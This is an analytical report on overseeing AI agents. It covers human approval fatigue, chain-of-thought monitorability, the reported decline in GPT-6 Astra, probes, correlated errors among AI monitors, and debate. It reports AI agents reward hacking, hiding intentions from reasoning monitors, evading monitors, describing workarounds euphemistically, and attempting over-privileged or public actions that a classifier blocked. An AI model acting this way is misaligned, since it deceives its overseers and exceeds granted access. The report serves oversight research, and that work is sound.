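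The evidence for load limits is indirect. The company described by He and colleagues had no such limit, and work bypassed its reviewers. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Claude Code already slows down in a related situation, returning to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But this rule responds to trouble with the agent and doesn't account for whether the user is overloaded. A limit on the review queue would also be easy to get around, because reviewers can clear the queue by clicking faster.

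Deliberate friction, such as making her write down her own decision first, is meant to prevent this, but it can easily become one more thing to click. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, conclude from earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues that an interruption helps only if it makes people think. How much each question covers may matter more than how many obstacles the reviewer faces. Anthropic's users approved 97% of single requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them. This suggests that they read plans, though it does not prove that they found more errors, since people may reject a plan because they want something different. The payment firm could ask its reviewer to judge one proposal for changing the refund code, with the related changes attached, instead of 40 separate commands.

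One reason for breaks and rotation is the decline that Anthropic saw within sessions, but the experiment did not test whether a break restores attention. Even early in their sessions, testers caught only 17% of the commands, so rest may be necessary but will not fix a poor arrangement.

Reserving some work for people has better support, at least for those still learning, because Shen and Tamkin found that AI use weakened the skills that reviewers need. Accountability may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. To use this effect, they propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain, without AI assistance, how it works and why they built it that way. If they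 failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had fixed the gap.

A small number of audits can be enough. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Random sampling works better here than in the payment example because the auditor is looking for a widespread loss of understanding, not for six bad actions among 6,000. The audits are still only a proposal, and they would take up the time of experts who are already in short supply.

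Seeded errors directly measure what a reviewer catches, and Anthropic's experiment shows that the test can be simple and safe, because the harness can ignore her approval of a planted change. But the payment firm would need a long time to get a useful estimate. If its reviewer sees six changes an hour and one in 20 is planted, 20 results take about 67 hours of reviewing. If she catches 16 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 60% and 90%. Planting errors more often would give a quicker answer, but she would also come to expect them and might do better in the test than in an ordinary week. The test is also limited to the kinds of error the firm has thought of.

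This number would still be a much better measure than approval rates. I think a firm that relies on human approval for anything important should know it.

### Judging outcomes instead of steps

Perhaps nobody needs to follow an agent's steps. A manager can usually tell from the finished work whether her employees did it properly, without watching them type. Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. In the port of Bun, for example, Sumner had a million automated checks and could throw bad code away before anyone used it.

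But the reviewers at He's company were already judging outcomes, since a pull request is a finished piece of work, and the agents produced pull requests faster than people could assess them. Reviewing outcomes instead of steps reduces the number of decisions, but each one takes longer to make well.

A good outcome can also hide a bad step. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. The automated check blocked both actions. Without it, both tasks would have looked successful to someone who asked only whether colleagues could open the report or whether the billing page worked. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a short summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system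 that did the work may also write the explanation and vouch for the result.

Timing is also a problem, because a reviewer cannot stop a payment that has already gone out. Anyone who judges only outcomes needs an independent way to recognise bad ones and a way to undo them. Shi and DiFranzo looked for such controls in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37 documents, but only six clearly described the points at which someone could stop the agent, four described independent validation and two described recovery. They chose documents that were rich in detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls that they do not publish.

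*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which stops or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over days or weeks and changes the system so that it does less harm in future. Judging outcomes suits systemic oversight. The payment firm could let its agents finish a batch of invoice layouts, then look at the results and retrain or replace whatever produced the bad ones. But a person has to decide on a change to the refund limit before it takes effect. With 75 seconds to decide, she will want to know why the worker proposed it, and the worker's own explanation is the quickest thing to read.

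## Does an AI system's written reasoning show why it acted?

Suppose a worker agent at the payment firm proposes to raise the limit on automatic refunds from $200 to $2,000. In its chain of thought, the agent mentions complaints about slow refunds, notes that staff already approve almost every request under $2,000, and concludes that a higher limit would save time. But its supervisor had also told it to make a failing test pass, and the test passes only with the higher limit. If the agent proposed the change to pass the test, the person in charge has spent her 75 seconds reviewing reasons that did not lead to the proposal.

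### Why models write down their reasoning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it puts all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations called a forward pass. Then it adds the token to the text and begins another pass. A single pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, so on a problem that needs more, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it in a later pass, much as a person multiplying large numbers uses paper.

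Developers build on this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn in this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Training reinforces the written reasoning because it leads to good answers, and if the reasoning also accurately describes how the model reached them, that is a by-product.

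Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, regards readable reasoning as a lucky by-product in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025). Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard, and they happen to use language that people can read. Korbak added that models had trouble keeping information out of the text even when told to.

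A model doesn't need written reasoning for an easy task. It can choose an answer in one pass and then write an explanation that played no part in the decision. The chain of thought should therefore reveal most about the model's decisions on hard tasks. But many harmful actions are easy. For example, raising a refund limit means changing one number, and a model could decide to do that without writing anything first.

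### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought describes what actually produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the chain of thought to predict or detect a given kind of behaviour. The worker's case for a higher refund limit is unfaithful if it leaves out the failing test, but a monitor looking for changes to refund limits would still catch the proposal because the new limit is in the text. Another worker might give a complete and honest account of a faulty change to the currency conversion code, and the monitor might miss the fault because it lacks enough information about exchange rates.

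Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran an experiment on each situation. In one, a small open model, DeepSeek-14B, checked 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with its written reasoning identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns of the same kind. This is modest evidence that the model's written reasoning was connected to its verdict.

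Three OpenAI models then acted as a jury. Given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, they graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It once unanimously accepted an explanation of a memory error that could not have happened. Two people who graded the same material agreed moderately well, so the material contained the information needed to grade the analyses, but the jury failed to use it. A developer who blamed such a result on unfaithful reasoning might spend months making the reasoning longer when the problem was the jury's grading.

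In the other experiment, the monitor succeeded. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that an expert endorsed one of the wrong answers. On 48 of 398 questions, the model answered correctly without the claim but chose the endorsed answer with it. One question asked what a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem best illustrated. The model correctly chose pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a small test set as influenced or uninfluenced by the claim.

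That perfect score does not show whether the written reasoning was faithful. The monitor did not need the reasoning, because a simple rule that looked only at the final answer would also have got all 22 right. The researchers also tried seven times to find where in the model the expert's claim took effect. They copied internal activity from a run without the claim into a run with it, to see whether the right answer came back, and found no place where this worked reliably. The mechanism may be spread across the model, or their methods may be too weak to find it.

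### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers have used planted hints to test faithfulness for several years. They ask a model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a leaked answer or the user's opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind on reasoning models in 2025 and summarized the result in their title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites this test and an earlier one as evidence that models often rely on a hint without mentioning it. In the professor experiment, 73% of the chains of thought that Li and colleagues examined referred to the expert, but this doesn't prove that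 the reasoning was honest, because a model can mention an expert's opinion, claim to set it aside and follow it anyway.

Written reasoning may be least informative when the model is given a hint, because the hint supplies the answer and leaves little to work out. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a benchmark by Wang and colleagues in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition affected the intermediate steps. The refund limit is close to the first case, because the worker can get the number from the failing test.

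Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, sort unfaithful reasoning into three kinds, each of which needs its own test. First, a model may settle on its answer and then make up reasons for it, which planted hints can expose. Second, it may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or cutting the text and checking whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the model relies on what the text says. Third, a model may carry information in its exact choice of words that an ordinary reader cannot see. If the model does worse after someone rewords the text without changing its apparent meaning, the original wording carried hidden information.

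No leading developer publishes results from a full set of these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both report faithfulness scores, but they measure faithfulness differently, so nobody can compare the scores.

### What a monitor gains from reading it

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it is sometimes incomplete. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to read the reasoning of a stronger one, o3-mini, during coding tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The result also suggested that a trusted older model could help monitor a newer,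 stronger one.

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* announced a suite of tests to measure what a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, divides the tests into three types. Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems that the model can solve only by certain steps, and check whether the monitor can identify those steps. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something that the testers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

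The score is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of good cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81. One that flags every case scores zero, because it flags all the good cases too.

In these tests, monitors generally did better when models wrote longer chains of thought, and monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. A developer can therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by letting it write more, though this takes more computing.

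Results like those of Baker and colleagues had already persuaded many researchers that readable reasoning was worth protecting. Korbak wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) with many co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The paper argues that systems which "think" in human language give people a rare chance to spot an intention to misbehave. It concedes that a monitor will miss some misbehaviour, as will every other known way to oversee AI. It also calls the opportunity fragile, because developers could destroy it without meaning to.

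OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught its agents' activity in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face if the system had been running at the time. This is the company's own judgement after the event, and Davies and Bearman add that the safeguard works only while the reasoning stays monitorable.

Schulz (2025) set out two things a developer would have to show before relying on chain-of-thought monitoring. The first is that the model cannot do anything dangerous without a chain of thought. The second is that monitoring can detect any dangerous ability that the chain of thought makes possible. If the first condition fails, a monitor can read the whole chain of thought and still miss the danger, because the model did not need to write about it.

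### How reasoning could stop being readable

Training is the most direct threat to the reliability of written reasoning. Suppose a developer finds that a model writes about cheating before it cheats, and starts penalising any chain of thought that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns a reward, training may favour the second. Baker and colleagues warned of this in 2025. In their summary of the research, Davies and Bearman say that penalties on content push models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour. The developer's monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the model would appear to have improved.

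One precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during reinforcement learning, so that no reward depends on its content. OpenAI does this, but it cannot remove every influence of training on the reasoning. Korbak lists indirect effects of training as a separate threat, since a model that learns to polish its final answers may start to polish its reasoning too. Developers can also train on the reasoning by mistake. A critical commentary on OpenAI's report, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, suggests that Claude models may have gained more control over their reasoning because Anthropic did so.

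Developers could also build models that reason without text. When a model writes a token, it reduces a long list of internal numbers, called a vector, to a single word or part of a word. In latent reasoning, the model passes the vector to the next step instead, which preserves more information and may use less computation, but people cannot read the vector. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading model that reasons entirely this way, although research models show that it can work, and competition gives companies a reason to try it. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* applies the planted-hint test to latent-reasoning models, because nobody yet knows how much monitorability remains when reasoning is no longer written as text.

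Reasoning can also drift into shorthand while staying in text. Davies and Bearman cite research by Schoen and colleagues in which leading models used words in ways that English readers would find unnatural. They also describe a recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. The report included "plain-language interpretations" beside the sub-agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers could not have followed the original.

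Shorthand causes more trouble in a supervision chain than in a single agent. If the payment firm's supervisor and worker agents came to share abbreviations, the person in charge might not understand a handoff that was clear to both agents. She could ask another AI system to translate, but she would then have to trust its translation. Reid and colleagues include methods like these among the oversight techniques that depend on properties of current models that may not last.

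Drift in legibility is at least easy to see. Davies and Bearman propose that developers use an AI grader, checked against human ratings, to score legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Google DeepMind already reports something similar. A firm could score a sample of its own handoffs this way each week and would notice a decline long before the text became useless.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

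OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra writes less reasoning, and more often writes none or almost none. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

In some tests the gap between Astra and Sol did not close. A patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion, much as in the older hint experiments. In coding tasks that had no honest solution, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote at length, but when both models wrote equally short chains of thought, Astra still did worse. This was partly, though not mainly, because Astra often presented its workaround as a normal way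 of organising the code, whereas Sol more openly described getting round a constraint. OpenAI does not read this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a euphemism may mislead a reviewer with 75 seconds as much as a lie would.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In two tests, this was because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information the testers had planted. OpenAI thinks some of the other gains reflect quirks of the tests. Monitors that also saw the reasoning still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

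The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate its figure. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the value at probably 15 to 40 minutes. It used 37 benchmarks, but Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on ten of them, so the tests were too easy to give a precise number.

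Even the low end would be a large increase, and it bears on Schulz's first condition. Mathematics problems differ from payment software, but if a model can, without writing anything, do mathematics that takes a person 15 minutes, a developer can no longer assume that its harmful actions would need written reasoning.

OpenAI also tested controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also disguise it, though it would not necessarily do so. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes evaded monitors, especially those that could read only its reasoning.

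OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long, complicated reasoning inside innocent text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that a harmful plan can include plenty of reasoning that looks harmless by itself. This is a good objection, because a worker planning to misdirect refunds would need to understand how the refund code works, just as an honest worker would.

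OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning more reliable at doing what its developer intends. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor, and a monitor raises fewer flags when it has less evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. This doubt applies less to evidence from what Astra did than to evidence from what it wrote.

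The cause of the decline is disputed. Korbak, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, attributes it to a jump in intelligence and rules out direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in architecture. The commentary argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It estimates that greater capability alone would have let Astra do 5 to 9 minutes of mathematics without writing, well short of 30. It also notes that OpenAI's research in March found that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder for a model to control. It adds that newer training data may contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

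Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers its reported use of looped transformers, which send information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. This lets a model do more computation between one written word and the next. Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, while *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* treats it as fact and reports OpenAI's view that the effect so far is small. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. One of them, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

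The dispute matters because a company can reverse a design decision, but if greater intelligence is the cause, the effect would return with every better model. Results from other developers are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. After Google adjusted for length, Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1, using the instruction that worked best. No other developer has reported a jump as large as Astra's, so greater capability may not fully explain it. The comparison is weak because the companies tested their own models and used different methods.

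OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing."

### Looking inside the model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the Astra results underscore the need for ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. The main candidate is interpretability research, which studies the internal activity of models.

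Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a topic or property from a model's internal vectors. They collect vectors from many runs, label each run by whether, for example, the model was discussing a security flaw, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then classify a new run without relying on the model's choice of words. In principle, it could detect that the failing test influenced the refund decision even if the worker never wrote about it.

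The code experiment by Li and colleagues shows why a high probe score can mislead. Their probes recognised three kinds of reasoning step with scores of 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a simple program using only the written text did about as well. The model was rereading its own reasoning during the test, so the probes may just have detected that text. Suppressing an internal pattern and seeing the verdict change was better evidence, because it tested whether the pattern affected the verdict.

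In the professor experiment, even such tests found no mechanism. *Beyond Training* (2026) classes monitoring of internal activity as research-stage, which seems right. Such monitoring can support or cast doubt on a particular explanation, but it cannot yet replace a chain of thought as a running account of what an agent is doing.

Training might also improve the written account. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers deliberately made models' reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it or by training against a monitor. Further training restored much of the lost monitorability. The method also helped with models that had not been impaired in this way. Both monitors that read the reasoning and probes of internal activity became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks.

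This is encouraging because it suggests that the decline can be reversed. But the training rewards a model for what its reasoning contains, which is close to what Baker and colleagues warned about. A developer would have to check the trained model with tests not used in the training, because the training might only have made the reasoning better at satisfying monitors.

Most firms cannot use any of these methods, because the developer keeps the model's internals private. Many cannot see the raw reasoning either. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI's programming interface gives customers only summaries and Google's gives them an encoded signature, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the reasoning itself. A summary can leave out the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs. In the UK institute's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber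 tasks.

Outside auditors may see more of a model's reasoning. METR received raw chains of thought from developers in a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have such access, along with enough detail about a model's design to check whether it still needs written reasoning. Developers have reasons to be careful about sharing the raw text, because rivals could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

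### What an auditor may conclude

If an auditor reads the worker's reasoning about the refund limit and finds nothing wrong, how reassuring that is depends on how often the same kind of reading catches a real problem. Suppose that one proposed change in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the monitor catches 80% of the harmful changes, about one in 4,700 of the changes it passes will be harmful. If it catches only 10%, the figure is about one in 1,060, hardly better than the original one in 1,000, though the text the auditor sees might look equally clean in both cases.

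An auditor therefore needs the monitor's catch rate, measured on similar tasks and the same model. A figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been out of date once a firm switched to Astra. An empty or very short chain of thought should count as missing evidence, not as a clean result.

Li and colleagues propose a way to report such findings. The auditor lists each link between the model's internal computation, its reasoning, its answer and the monitor's verdict, and marks it as supported by a test, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion may rest only on supported links, or on assumed ones that the auditor states as conditions. Applied to the professor experiment, this method would let a university use the monitor to flag swayed answers on similar questions, but not present the reasoning to students as a true account of how the model reached its answer.

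The same rule would let the payment firm's auditor say that a tested monitor found no sign of a particular problem in the reasoning, but not that the worker gave its real reason or had no other reason. The finding also does not cover kinds of harm that the monitor was not looking for.

Suspicious reasoning is more useful to an auditor, because a written plan to cheat is a strong reason to stop and investigate, though it isn't proof. Some of Sol's reasoning alarmed monitors because the model had tried a forbidden shortcut and then undone it, which only a record of its actions could show.

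For a single important decision, the firm can use the method of the hint experiments and give the worker the same task several times in a sandbox, with and without the failing test. If the worker proposes the higher limit only when the test is present, the person in charge has evidence that the test influenced the proposal. The chain of thought did not show this, and she can find it out without relying on the worker's own explanation.

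## Can AI supervisors be relied on to report on the systems below them?

Rerunning the refund task in a sandbox helps the person in charge only when she already doubts the decision. With 6,000 actions an hour, she will hear about most doubtful decisions from the 10 supervisor agents, through the coordinator. For that to happen, a supervisor has to notice the problem and the coordinator has to pass the warning on.

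### What reaches the person at the top

Suppose again that six of the 6,000 actions each hour are harmful, and that the supervisors flag 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. On average, they catch 5.4 of the six harmful actions and raise about 60 false alarms. The coordinator receives about 65 flags an hour, of which about 8% are real. Most flags are false despite the low false-alarm rate because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one.

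If the coordinator passes on 90% of the real flags, the person hears about 81% of the harmful actions (0.9 × 0.9). Over an eight-hour day, she is not told of roughly nine of the 48 harmful actions. Another level with the same 90% rate would lower the share she hears about to 73%.

In return, the coordinator shortens her list. If it discards nine in ten false alarms, she gets about 11 flags an hour instead of 65, and nearly half of them are real. But she could read all 65 in 33 minutes at 30 seconds each, so a firm of this size would do better to send the supervisors' flags straight to her and let the coordinator comment on them but not delete any. With ten times as many workers, she would need the filter, because each hour would bring 650 flags that take more than five hours to read.

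Even 81% is far better than the 2% she would find by random sampling. This advantage depends on the supervisors catching 90% of the harm and raising few false alarms.

### How often AI reviewers notice a mistake

Some AI checks catch close to 90% of the problems they look for, as Anthropic's classifier did with dangerous commands that most human testers approved. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws in their own code, using 89 AI-written programs in which a mathematical proof tool had confirmed a security flaw. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the models can tell vulnerable programs from safe ones, since a reviewer that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89.

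Models do much worse at telling whether code works. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked ten current models to review finished code. Each model judged 2,180 pieces, half of them wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same author for the same request. The models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. For every model, the share of wrong code it rejected was at most 15 percentage points higher than the share of correct code it rejected.

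Lenient supervisors of this kind would flag at most one or two of the payment firm's six harmful actions an hour. Strict ones would catch more but would also raise 2,500 to 3,500 false alarms. The comparison is rough, because Cuadron and Gupta tested whole pieces of code rather than single actions, and the agents that wrote the wrong examples had already missed the errors. However, a supervisor faces the same selection, because it mostly sees work that a worker believes is finished.

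Giving the reviewer more time to reason does not solve the problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Claude 5.5 models named the actual defect more often at higher effort settings, but at every setting they wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected.

These results probably differ because of what the reviewer has to know. Anyone who reads a command that deletes a customer database can see that it is dangerous, but judging whether a refund function is correct requires knowing what the firm wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. If the payment firm writes down that refunds above $200 need approval, a supervisor can check the code against that rule.

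AI reviewers can miss most of what human reviewers catch, especially when the judgement is hard to write down in advance. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on agent instruction files, the documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. The AI reviewers tried to find the concerns that human reviewers had raised. They found 5% to 7% of the concerns that could be checked against facts, such as an outdated command. The best of them found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all. The missed concerns mattered to the files' authors, who acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those they caught.

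A missed mistake also makes later work worse. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents 280 chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the one before. An agent that had made an unnoticed mistake failed the next request about twice as often. Once a check had confirmed the agents' code, they built on it almost as successfully as on code written by people, so the quality of their code was not the main problem. On average, agents completed 51% of the chains. The figure rose to 59% when they learned from an outside check each time a request had failed verification and had one chance to repair the code.

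### Correlated errors

Adding a second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if the second monitor misses 60% of the actions that the first one missed, 6% of harmful actions get past both.

For two monitors with the same miss rate p, the general rule is:

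share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the monitors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors always fail together. If p is 10%, a correlation of 0.56 gives 6%.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that correlation among three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The 6% figure only illustrates what such a correlation would do to monitoring, because the models were not asked to spot harmful actions.

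Adding more monitors of the same kind hardly helps. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of shared errors in a tree of agents. With probability ρ, all the agents reporting to the same point are right or wrong together, and otherwise they err independently. In that model, if each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and ρ is 0.56, 6.0% of harmful actions get past two monitors and 5.6% get past ten. If the errors were independent, only one harmful action in ten billion would get past all ten.

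Statisticians express the same loss as an effective number of votes. For n judges it is n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), so the three leading models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, so a coordinator that treated nine matching reports as nearly certain would be overconfident.

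A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, against 91% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

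Part of the explanation is that capable models tend to resemble one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so some agreement is expected by chance. The measure subtracts this chance agreement and divides the remainder by the largest remainder possible. It also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

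Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges still showed the bias after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. The researchers could not show that similarity causes the bias, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

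Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The 60% in the example of two monitors is a different measure, of how often the second monitor fails when the first has failed. Two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company or were both more accurate.

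Kim and colleagues then used models as judges and found a problem for any supervisor weaker than its workers. A judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself and marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones.

Correlation does less harm when one agent relays another's warnings. The figure of 81% applies if the coordinator is equally likely to drop any real flag. If it recognises mostly the same harmful actions as the supervisors, with a correlation of 0.56, about 86% of real flags get through. Similar models can therefore agree well about the flags they exchange, while harmful actions that none of them recognises go unflagged.

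### Judging work that is too hard for the judge

In the cases discussed so far, the person could recognise harm once somebody showed it to her. Researchers on recursive oversight study what happens when the work is too difficult for her to judge. Most of this research builds on three proposals from 2018.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person who faces a hard question splits it into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines their answers. For example, to learn whether new payment software is safe, she might ask one copy which functions can send money, and then ask others whether each of those functions checks the refund limit. The developer then trains the assistant to produce the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person uses the improved assistant to answer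 harder questions and produce better training material.

She still judges how to divide the question and how to combine the answers. Her judgement is only useful if the question divides into parts that someone can answer without understanding the whole, and if small errors do not build up as the answers are combined. The original experiments used simple algorithmic problems, which were easy to divide. In harder cases, helpers that each look at one function might all miss a fault that arises from the interaction of six.

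*AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, describes two AI systems arguing for opposing answers while a person decides who wins. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the argument should narrow to a point small enough for her to check. At the payment firm, one system might claim that the new code never skips the refund limit, and the other would have to point to a line that does. She then needs to read only that line.

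In a debate between two AI systems, a human judge rules on the last disputed point and decides which system argued more truthfully. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An early experiment tested it on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debating systems, one honest and one not, chose the pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time.

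A dishonest debater may instead produce an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when debate remains sound against such arguments. The two debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge, which would remove the reason for having two.

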